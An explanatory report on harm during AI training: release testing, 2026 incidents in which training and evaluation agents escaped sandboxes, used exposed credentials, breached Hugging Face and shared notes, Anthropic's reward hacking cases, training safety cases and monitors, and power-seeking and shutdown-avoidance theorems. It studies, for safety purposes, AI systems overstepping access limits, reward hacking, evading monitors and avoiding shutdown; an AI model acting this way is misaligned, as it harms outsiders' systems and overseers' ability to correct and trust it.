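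### Testing each update before release

The other safeguard is to release an update only when there is enough evidence that it performs well. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) use a fifth of the available data to find a promising new policy and the rest to test it. They calculate a lower confidence bound from the test data, which has a probability of at most δ of exceeding the policy's true performance. They release the policy only if this bound reaches a chosen standard, such as the performance of the current policy.

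Suppose 10 percent of users click on an advert under the current policy, and a new policy's estimated click rate is 11 percent. With data from 1,000 users, the 95 percent lower bound on the new policy's rate is about 9.4 percent, so the company keeps the current policy. With 10,000 users, the bound is about 10.5 percent, and the company can release the new one.

The new policy does not have to serve anyone during the test. If the current policy shows an advert 20 percent of the time and the new one would show it 60 percent of the time, the method gives each recorded showing a weight of three. It multiplies the weights of all the decisions in a session, so ten such showings give a weight of 59,049. A few records can then dominate the estimate, so the method may need a lot of data.

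In a standard simulated task where a car must get up a hill, the strictest version of the test could approve an improvement after 900 attempts. The allowed error rate was 5 percent, but the observed rate of bad approvals was below 0.6 percent in that task and zero in two others, one of which used marketing data from a large company.

The 5 percent applies to each test, however. If a company runs 20 independent tests on bad updates and each test errs at its full 5 percent rate, the chance of at least one bad release is

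1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

At one release every five hours, 20 releases take about four days. The original paper gave a much lower limit of 2δ for any number of rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected it to kδ for k rounds, which reaches 100 percent after 20 rounds. Thomas says it is an open question whether the 64 percent formula is a valid limit for the algorithm, because the algorithm's tests share data and are not independent.

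A company can make each test stricter. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) divides the allowed error among the candidates it tests. Running 20 tests at 0.25 percent each would keep the total under 5 percent, but each would need about three times as much data as a test at 5 percent to confirm the same improvement. For a loop with no planned end, the company could allow an error of δ/(k(k + 1)) in the kth test. The sum of these allowances never exceeds δ, for the same reason that the total risk stays finite under the 1/t² schedule. With δ at 5 percent, the 20th test would need about five times as much data as a test at 5 percent.

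A larger A/B test would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, at least if it had measured only whether users liked the answers. It would have made the company more confident in releasing the update. A confidence bound applies only to the quantity measured, and in this case users' approval did not measure the harm.

Thomas and colleagues also warn that their guarantee is only approximate if the future doesn't resemble the past, which they note is why advertisers often retrain their policies daily. When users adapt to each release, a new policy passes its test on data from people who have not yet encountered it.

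## Frontier models that cause harm while still in training

A company that tests each update before release controls when customers first use its model. But a model that is learning to use software tools can affect outsiders before then, because it practises on real computers.

### Why training can have outside effects

In the cliff grid, the agent's actions affect nothing outside the program that computes each move, so the worst possible outcome is a low score. The same is true in a robot simulator.

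Unlike an agent trained in a simulator, a tool-using language model runs commands on a real computer during reinforcement learning. The developer sets a task, such as completing a spreadsheet or repairing a program, and the model writes a command, reads the output, and then writes the next one. A grading program scores the whole attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers try to contain the effects of the commands with a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. But sandbox software has flaws of its own, and the sandbox is often connected to other systems so that the model can do useful work. A mistake in the sandbox can give the model access to somebody else's computer.

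A training run consists of a huge number of attempts, many simultaneous. If one attempt in 100,000 led to an unauthorised action outside the sandbox, a million attempts would produce ten such actions on average. The attempts can also affect one another. According to OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 security incident, agents in training runs in May 2026 left notes in shared storage and other agents found them, so one agent's discovery could help the rest.

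A model in training has had only part of its safety training and often lacks the protections of a released model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model broke into computer systems during a hacking exercise. Adding ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

Finally, training can make a rare bad action common. One example is *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the developer did not intend. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task succeed 10 percent of the time, while 0.1 percent of attempts break the rules and always succeed. If each round of training favours behaviours in proportion to their success rates, the odds of rule-breaking rise tenfold per round, and after three rounds it makes up about 50 percent of attempts. Real updates are much smaller but push in the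 same direction. If a task is impossible to do as intended, only rule-breaking can earn reward.

OpenAI found that it had accidentally set such tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online documents, but it had no internet access. It kept looking for a way out of the sandbox but didn't find one. Random variation between attempts may produce the first bad action, as exploration does in the cliff grid, but the reward makes it more common. This process is closer to the grid in which someone has entered the cliff penalty as +100.

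### The incidents and pauses of 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during a training run that should have had none. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model sent queries to a public chatbot while working on an information-search task. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

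The known damage from this incident is slight. Kahn also mentions the research firm Transluce's claim that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, but it isn't clear whether that agent was in training.

Earlier training runs also had outside effects. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file used another person's exposed credentials on an outside website. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was.

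In the best-known incident of the year, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation, which measures what a model can do without updating it, and OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off. Earlier training had shaped the agents' policies, but those policies were not changing during the evaluation, so this was not a case of harm during learning.

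Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also interrupted its training that summer, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The table compares its interruptions with OpenAI's two pauses. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first of OpenAI's pauses.

| When in 2026 | Company | Interruption | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
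| February | Anthropic | Return to a copy of Mythos Preview from three days earlier | Reward hacking in the training run |
| April | Anthropic | Freeze of about a month on changes to training environments | Flawed environments arriving faster than staff could check them |
| From late July | OpenAI | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach and the hacking ability of a forthcoming model |
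| Summer | Anthropic | Pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments | Unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations |
| Late September to 1 October | OpenAI | Pause in training and evaluation of the most capable models | The training incident of 20 September |

Both midsummer pauses followed evaluations. The companies stopped training because a model that misbehaves in a test might also misbehave in a training run, where it makes far more attempts. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the early training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

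### Training without internet access

After the July breach, OpenAI reduced the connections through which a model might reach the internet but kept some for tasks such as logging. According to Business Standard, the company then had its own agents attack the remaining services, and they found weaknesses in almost every one. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and plans to do so until it considers its other safeguards adequate.

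One advantage of the ban over methods that restrict each trial policy is that it applies to every policy in the run and requires no estimate of how dangerous any of them is. It also makes training more like training in a closed simulator while keeping the real software.

But the ban protects outsiders only while the isolation holds, and it does little to protect the company's own systems. In July, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to one of its internal research clusters. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when they reported in October.

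The ban may also postpone part of the problem, because a model that has never used the live internet in training will first do so in an evaluation or in actual use, where its habits may not carry over. The same problem arises for an agent trained with solid ground in place of the cliff. OpenAI's answer in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is to widen access in stages, from research to internal use and then to customers, with a safety review before each expansion.

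### What a safety case for training must show

OpenAI's rules used to focus on release. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needed safeguards against severe harm before deployment, and only one with "Critical" capability needed them earlier. METR had already argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that focusing on release was a mistake. Testing before release suits products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but it does nothing about an AI agent that pursues unintended goals inside the company, which METR thought could happen even during training.

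METR added that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw a model from its customers, but once the trained model exists, someone can steal it even if training has stopped. METR accepted that tests before release are probably necessary, but also asked for earlier testing, better forecasts of what a model will be able to do, and closer internal monitoring. It gave no example of a model causing harm in training, but the incidents of May and September 2026 are mild examples.

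A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

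On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that would make a documented safety argument part of the decision to run frontier training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and that the argument rests on the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring of its actions. The blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists the operational measures, including approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, a record of dissenting views, and the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

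A case for training a model has to cover different questions from a case for releasing it. In the table, a *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved during training.

| | Case for release | Case for training |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One finished model | Every policy the run will pass through |
| What developers can test beforehand | The model itself | Earlier checkpoints and previous runs |
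| Main protection | The model's alignment and the controls around it | The sandbox and monitoring |
| Effect of monitoring on the model | None, if the model no longer learns | The model may learn to evade it |

The argument for the first row has to cover every policy the agent tries, as theorems on zero constraint violation do. Nobody can test a policy that does not exist yet, so the argument has to hold even if some policies turn out badly. OpenAI therefore relies more on containment and monitoring during training, and more on alignment as a model gains access to the outside world.

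If the grader gives no reward for rule-breaking that a monitor catches, training favours the kinds of rule-breaking that the monitor misses. If the monitor catches 90 percent of attempts, for example, the other 10 percent still earn full reward. Anthropic says it modified the monitor in its training environments to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it. For the same reason, OpenAI's guidelines would keep automated graders from seeing the model's written reasoning, where a monitor might find evidence of cheating.

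People also have to react in time. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, an alert should go out within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects a problem, and staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system detects a problem. The guidelines recommend a system that pauses the run automatically. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

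Some months before the guidelines appeared, Feakins and colleagues made the broader complaint that most AI safety cases argue a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe by pointing to the decisions that made a crash unlikely, from the start of the design onwards, rather than to the lack of crashes in testing. A safety case for training is a step towards this approach, but Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, since decisions at one stage affect the others. That objection would apply to guidelines that cover only reinforcement learning, and it seems a good one, because a habit of cheating that a model picks up in training can reappear in an evaluation or in a product.

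Another dispute concerns how much harm to outsiders a training run may risk. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI treats training as something that must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan would allow training only with a guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems. The post's position is that some expected damage is acceptable if it is limited to what OpenAI can pay for, and if OpenAI does pay. This position needs a believable upper limit on the damage, as do the proofs that let an agent try untested policies with a small probability. No one has established such a limit for an agent that can break into other companies' computers.

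In November, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building models beyond agreed capability levels. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first level would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. InfoCom notes that the proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced.

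### A passing stage or a lasting fault

Models may still exceed their authority after their safety training is finished. In 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished candidate, partly because it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It also did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another model, already in limited use by employees, that took unwanted actions its earlier tests had not covered. Neither is the model from the September incident, so these cases don't prove that its behaviour would have lasted, but they make it unsafe to assume that further training would have removed it.

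Some evidence from training runs suggests a lasting fault. OpenAI reviewed one run that contributed to the main model in the July breach. As training went on, the model probed systems outside its task more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI found that training had rewarded such behaviour and so reinforced it.

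In February, Anthropic noticed its Mythos Preview model writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments that had produced them.

Anthropic also tested the effect of bad training tasks directly. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, then put it in scenarios where another language model simulated the results of every command. The trained model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack outside systems. The version from before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree, so the training itself produced the problem. However, Anthropic had chosen the environments for their flaws. It also found that suitable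 alignment training can substantially reduce reward hacking, so the problem may be fixable.

OpenAI's measurements have a different weakness. They come from training attempts, so they may partly reflect a change in the tasks. In the July evaluation, 22 percent of the tasks had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 percent of those agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If impossible tasks became more common late in a training run, the rate of misconduct could rise even if the model had not changed. OpenAI also looked at only part of one run, using monitors it had improved with hindsight.

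To settle the question, a developer could save checkpoints at regular intervals, including the release version, and give each one the same tasks, some of them impossible, in a closed simulator. The developer would count every attempt to exceed a task's limits, whether or not it succeeds, and run the test both with and without the safeguards used in products. The behaviour was a passing stage if the rate of attempts rises and then falls almost to zero without the safeguards, but the model still has the fault if the rate falls only with them.

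It takes about 3,000 attempts without a violation to show, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000. Twenty checkpoints would take 60,000, a modest number for a company that reviewed millions of attempts after the July breach. A harder problem is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

Outside researchers have begun to get the access this would require. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the July breach, but they concentrated on 7 to 13 July rather than the earlier training incidents (METR, 2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. According to the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company with access to selected checkpoints and training data. They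 will examine OpenAI's claim that training did not give models an incentive to work covertly against their developers, and will publish their findings, though OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence. This claim is narrower than the question of whether models outgrow their misconduct, because an agent can also exceed its authority openly.

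## When the learning phase matters more than the limit

A fault that an agent outgrows can still do more harm than one it keeps. Suppose that learning lasts L rounds, with an average of a failures per round, and that the settled policy then runs for M rounds with b failures per round. The learning phase causes more failures if

L × a > M × b

An agent that learns for 1,000 rounds at a failure rate of 1 percent is expected to fail 10 times. If its settled policy fails in 0.01 percent of rounds, 10 more failures are expected over the next 100,000 rounds. If the agent is used for only 20,000 rounds after learning, five sixths of its expected failures occur during learning. If it is used for a million, the settled policy is expected to fail 100 times, so the 10 failures during learning hardly matter.

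A changing environment can keep the agent from ever reaching a long settled period. If the agent has to learn from scratch every 50,000 rounds, each cycle has 1,000 learning rounds with 10 expected failures and 49,000 settled rounds with 4.9. The learning phase then causes about two thirds of the expected failures, however many cycles there are. At these failure rates, it causes more than half of them whenever the changes come less than 101,000 rounds apart. If the agent has less to relearn and can adapt in 200 rounds at the same failure rate, learning causes 2 expected failures per cycle and the settled policy causes about 5.

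The comparison also assumes that the failure rate eventually settles. Under the 1/t schedule, the agent has no settled phase to compare with, because each tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds about 2.3 expected failures.

### Permanent harm, copies and discounting

When injuries are permanent, early failures do more harm because people live with the injuries longer. Suppose each failure injures one person, and the harm is the number of rounds from the injury to the end of the run. An injury during learning then lasts nearly the whole run, while one caused by the settled policy lasts half the service life on average. In the example, this raises the break-even point from 100,000 settled rounds to about 200,000.

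If a single failure ends the run, each agent can fail only once, so when more than half of all agents fail while learning, the learning phase accounts for most failures however long the service life is. With a 1 percent chance of failure per round, only about one agent in 23,000 would survive 1,000 rounds of learning, and the settled policy's failure rate would have almost no effect on the total number of failures.

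With many copies of an agent, whether the learning phase matters more than the limit depends on how the copies learn. If each copy learns separately, failures during learning and failures after it both grow in proportion to the number of copies, so the break-even point stays the same. If one agent learns and 1,000 copies then use its policy, the copies match its 10 learning failures after 100 rounds each, so the limit soon matters more.

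When copies share one policy that the developer is still updating, the learning phase can include far more requests than learning requires, because each version serves all the users until the next one arrives. Suppose a policy needs 20 updates to settle and each version handles 25 million requests, about as many as at Cursor. The learning phase then covers 500 million requests, even if a small fraction would have been enough to learn from.

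Discounting also gives the learning phase more weight because it comes first. The next table uses the same failure rates and assumes the settled policy runs forever.

| Discount factor γ | Discounted failures while learning | Discounted failures afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 6.3 | 0.04 |
| 0.9999 | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.99999 | 9.95 | 9.90 |
| 0.999999 | 10.0 | 99.9 |

It's hard to justify discounting injuries in this way, since an injury next year is as bad as one today. But γ can also be the probability that the system stays in use after each round. If its operator has a 0.1 percent chance of replacing it after each round, γ is 0.999, and nearly all the expected failures come from learning. At the other extreme, an analyst who looks only at the average harm per round over an endless run gives the learning phase no weight.

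### When the settled policy matters more

If an agent learns in a closed simulator and its developer then freezes the policy, L × a is zero outside the simulator, so all the real-world harm comes from the finished policy. Freezing also prevents further learning from correcting a mistake, such as one learned from an inaccurate simulator.

A long service life can justify a longer and more harmful learning phase. Suppose a second 1,000 rounds of learning, again with a 1 percent failure rate, would halve the settled failure rate to 0.005 percent. The extra learning causes 10 failures, then prevents 5 in every 100,000 rounds of service. It breaks even after 200,000 rounds and prevents a net 40 failures over a million. This calculation treats failures as interchangeable, so it doesn't settle whether the people who use the agent early should bear the risk for those who come later.

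In other cases the agent becomes more dangerous as it learns. This can happen when the reward is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. Suppose a developer generates candidate policies and keeps the one with the highest measured score. For most candidates the score equals the true value, which is never above 10. One in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the measure, so it scores 50 although its true value is −50. With 10 candidates, the developer has a 1 percent chance of choosing an exploiting policy. With 1,000 the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100 percent.

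This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw on recent theorems about when the law applies. The effect of stronger optimisation depends on how common very large true values of a policy are compared with very large errors in its score. If the large true values are more common, stronger optimisation keeps helping. As large errors become relatively more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

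The theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the errors can grow in many directions that the reward doesn't constrain. This worry is reasonable, but it rests on argument rather than measurement. They also note that developers can't tell in advance where optimisation turns harmful, because developers have no exact formula for what they want. Maier and colleagues recommend leaving a safety margin by stopping training early or limiting the model's capacity.

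For such an objective, the failure rates in the first example might be reversed, with early policies safer than the settled one. A thousand rounds of learning at a 0.01 percent failure rate would cause 0.1 expected failures, and a settled policy that failed in 1 percent of rounds would cause as many in 10 rounds.

A frozen policy may also behave worse in use than it did in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers policies with roughly human-level general ability that have learned goals their developers did not intend. It argues that they would behave well as long as they expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, as they usually would in training, and would seek power more directly once they noticed that training was over. The argument is about future systems, and the paper calls part of it speculation. If the argument is right, a low failure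 rate in training would be no evidence of a low rate afterwards.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known converged-policy analysis in AI safety is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes that have finitely many states, and they define the power of a state s as

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

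Here V*(s) is the value of the state under the optimal policy for some reward function, R(s) is the reward for already being in the state, and the average is over many possible reward functions. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Power is therefore the average ability to achieve a goal from that state. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state in which the agent is permanently shut down has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get whatever reward that state has. A state where it can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

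The theorems compare actions by counting reward functions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Dying is best in two of them, and staying alive is best in the other four, simply because it leads to more outcomes.

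Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Under some conditions on the layout of the environment, if the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. This count includes all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. When only the long-run average reward matters, optimal policies also tend to avoid shutdown, because a shutdown state leads nowhere else.

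The result covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues state that it does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than pick one arbitrarily. Even optimal policies don't always choose the action that leads to more power. In one small environment with random rewards, that action is optimal only a third of the time.

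An appendix to the paper shows how the analysis can go wrong for an agent that is still learning. The agent can go left, where it can easily reach either of two final outcomes, or right, where there are three. Two of the outcomes on the right each require one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10 billion. An optimal policy would take those actions if they led to the best reward, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find them. The table shows the power of each side when rewards are random between 0 and 1.

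| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Agent that hasn't found the two hidden actions | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The optimal agent gains power by going right but the learner gains it by going left, so a converged-policy analysis would predict the wrong direction for any real learner.

### Ngo's objection and Turner's retraction

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a broader objection in an online discussion with Alex Turner, the lead author of the theorems. Turner had already agreed that the path an agent takes through the space of policies matters too. Ngo replied that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided". Under the optimal policy for human reproduction, for example, people would probably be born with enormous amounts of knowledge, but knowing this doesn't help predict what people actually do.

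Turner disagreed, pointing out that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy. Even if real agents never get there, he argued, researchers should understand what happens at the optimum, which is also the easiest case to analyse. He thought that anyone who believes an AI design is unsafe at the optimum but safe on realistic training paths should have a strong explanation. He conceded that the convergence proofs he had in mind apply to agents that store their estimates in tables, and that nobody uses such agents for serious applications.

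Ngo thought this concession decided the matter. Almost none of the interesting convergence results hold for neural networks, so almost no interesting agent has been shown to converge. He added that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, would take infinite computing power to find, and isn't needed to make predictions. He said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft but could still predict that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

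Turner compared his theory to a physicist's model of a cow as a sphere, which one can improve by adding the details that matter. Ngo answered that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon. In his view, an optimal policy in table form resembles a cheat sheet, which gives the same answers as skill in very simple cases but reveals little about how skill works.

Ngo also argued that, even if training worked perfectly on its own terms, the goals an agent learns may be very different from the reward functions its developers write. Neural networks might, for instance, easily learn to follow rules but struggle to learn long-term planning. Agents trained on almost any reward could then perform well without seeking power. Turner accepted that this mattered but still doubted that the theory made people reason worse.

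Turner later added a note to his original reply, saying that Ngo had been right about optimal policies. He called ignoring Ngo a serious error that made his own work much less influential than it could have been. He still thinks the theorems reveal something interesting about agents that plan with goals of their own, but not about policies that are optimal for a training reward.

The retraction therefore concerns what the theorems apply to, not whether they are true. Ngo's main point is also mathematically correct, since the Q-learning theorem covers only look-up tables. But the absence of a proof doesn't show that trained agents end up far from the optimum in the ways that matter, and a program can be far from optimal and still be good enough to resist being switched off. Ngo also didn't conclude that advanced AI would be harmless. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*,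 which he co-wrote, predicts that dangerous agents will seek power because of goals they have learned.

### Extending the theorems to trained agents

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality and consider any procedure that turns a set of adjustable numbers, such as a reward function, into a decision. The procedure is *retargetable* from one group of outcomes to another if rearranging the numbers can switch its choice from the first group to the second. If every setting of the numbers that leads to death has n different rearrangements that lead to survival, and no two settings share a rearrangement, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

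Very simple procedures qualify. For example, a program might receive a number from 1 to 6 and let Pac-Man die only if the number is 1, so that five of the six settings keep him alive. A program that picks one of the three endings at random also qualifies, because Pac-Man survives two times out of three whatever the setting, but a program that always chooses death does not. These examples show that the theorem is broad, but also that "power-seeking" means little in it, because a random choice has no goal.

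The definition does not require training to have finished. Training that stops after 1,000 updates also turns a reward function into a policy, so the theorem could apply to a half-trained agent. But someone would have to show that this shortened process is retargetable, which is difficult for a large neural network. Turner and Tadepalli present their claims about powerful future training methods as speculation.

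Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from what an agent has learned. They call a goal *training-compatible* if the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible for that goal. In CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far right during training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both training-compatible. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to pick any of the training-compatible goals.

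The agent then enters a situation it never met in training and can either shut down or carry on. Their proof works by swapping rewards:

1. Take a training-compatible goal for which shutting down is best. The shutdown state gives its reward once. Some other state, which the agent can return to again and again, gives its reward many times.
2. Since shutting down is still better, the shutdown state must have the higher reward of the two.
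3. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher one repeatedly, so carrying on is better.
4. The agent saw neither state in training, so the swapped goal is training-compatible too.

Suppose γ is 0.9, shutdown has a reward of 5, and the agent could instead go straight to a room with a reward of 0.4 and stay there. Staying is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4 on arrival, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes staying worth 50 and shutdown only 0.4. If there are n suitable rooms, each goal that leads the agent to shut down has n counterparts that lead it to carry on. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, or 90 percent for nine rooms.

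A state is suitable only if the agent can reach it soon enough and return often enough for its discounted visits to add up to more than one. If the agent first reaches a state on its tenth step and returns every 20 steps, the visits add up to 0.44 for γ = 0.9 and to 5.0 for γ = 0.99. The result is therefore stronger for more farsighted agents.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and ask others to relax them. One is that no reward is negative. In the cliff grid the agent loses a point at every step, which would give it an incentive to stop early. Another is that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. They also assume that the agent learns a goal.

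The assumption of a random goal leaves out the learning process. A commenter on an online version of the paper objected that it treats learning as "magic". Real training changes the agent each time it sees data, so the order of its experiences can matter, and saved copies from different points in training would be informative. Some goals may also be hard or impossible for a given algorithm to learn. The commenter suggested that developers might be able to use this to design algorithms that can't learn bad goals.

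This objection can reverse the conclusion. With nine rooms, the count gives one goal that favours shutdown for every nine that don't. If training were 20 times as likely to produce the first kind of goal as any one of the others, the agent would shut down with probability 20/29, about 69 percent. The bias could also go the other way and raise the probability that the agent avoids shutdown above 90 percent. The direction and size of the bias depend on the path of learning, which the theorem leaves out.

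### What counting goals can show

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) questions whether the theorems would support fears of a catastrophe even for optimal agents. Those fears require agents that want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. The theorems show at most a tendency to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad compares this with money, which is useful for many of his goals, though he wouldn't rob a bank to get it.

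He also objects to counting reward functions as if nobody had designed them. Suppose an agent can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Helping is best in only a quarter of the possible ways to rearrange the moral values of these four acts, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent to harm her.

His cleverest example is the Dreamland Problem. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 991 states and the rest of the world has nine where the agent could stay, the highest reward is in Dreamland for 99.1 percent of possible arrangements. By the same counting, most agents would enter Dreamland and remain there. A defender of the theorems could reply that a sensible agent would see Dreamland as another form of shutdown, but then the number of states no longer predicts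 anything. Or the defender could accept the result, in which case designers have a simple way to make agents harmless.

Krakovna and Kramar's bound has a similar weakness, although Thorstad doesn't analyse their paper. If a modeller treats a room as one state, the bound guarantees that at least half of the goals avoid shutdown. Dividing the same room into ten squares where the agent can stay raises that guarantee to 91 percent, even though only the description has changed.

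Thorstad argues against the catastrophic conclusion, which Turner and colleagues had said their results did not prove. A weaker claim, that power is useful for most goals, may still hold. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Thorstad and other sceptics with a more general model, in which the agent can rank final outcomes in any way and chooses the option with the highest expected value. He finds some truth in the claim, but it often predicts little because in many situations one can't rank an agent's options by power without already knowing something about its goals.

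Tarsney finds that power-seeking arguments are more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could serve any goal well. Half-trained agents are presumably much further from such power, so these arguments are likely to be least informative about the learning phase. His model also leaves out learning, since the agent already knows its options and their probabilities.

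### Which way training pushes

The best defence of studying the limit is that the behaviour that earns the most reward indicates the direction in which training changes an agent, even if the agent never reaches the limit. This is because training makes rewarded behaviour more common. The reasoning holds for GPT-4o's flattery and Composer's excessive questions, although neither model was anywhere near optimal.

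Turner used a related argument in his discussion with Ngo. Nobody can predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov will open a game, but we can be confident he won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that most goals are easier to achieve without being shut down, a highly capable agent should see it too. The agent must be competent and plan ahead for this argument to hold, but it need not be optimal.

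Training can reinforce a behaviour only if the model tries it. Suppose a model initially breaks out of its sandbox in one attempt in a billion, and a training run has a million attempts. The chance that it breaks out during the run is about 0.1 percent, so training will almost certainly never reinforce the behaviour, however large the reward would be. If the initial rate were one in 1,000, the run would contain about a thousand examples to reinforce, even though the optimal policy is the same in both cases.

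The direction can also change during learning. In the cliff grid, for example, Sarsa keeps the agent away from the edge until exploration has faded. A prediction based on the limit would miss this earlier behavior.

Maier and colleagues rely on both sides of this dispute. They argue that trained models almost never satisfy their objective exactly, because data, computing power and model size are limited. They also cite Turner and colleagues' theorem to support their prediction that strongly optimised AI will resist control. The two claims are compatible if the theorem is used only to show the direction of training. But then the prediction also requires evidence that current training rewards resistance and that models try it often enough to learn it.

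Knowing which way training pushes behaviour helps to judge whether b is likely to be higher or lower than a in the break-even comparison. If training pushes towards safer behaviour, a developer who wants to reduce total harm should look first at the early policies. If it pushes towards less safe behaviour, stopping sooner may help more than any restriction on exploration. The developer can find out how many failures to expect in either phase only by measuring the policies that training produces.
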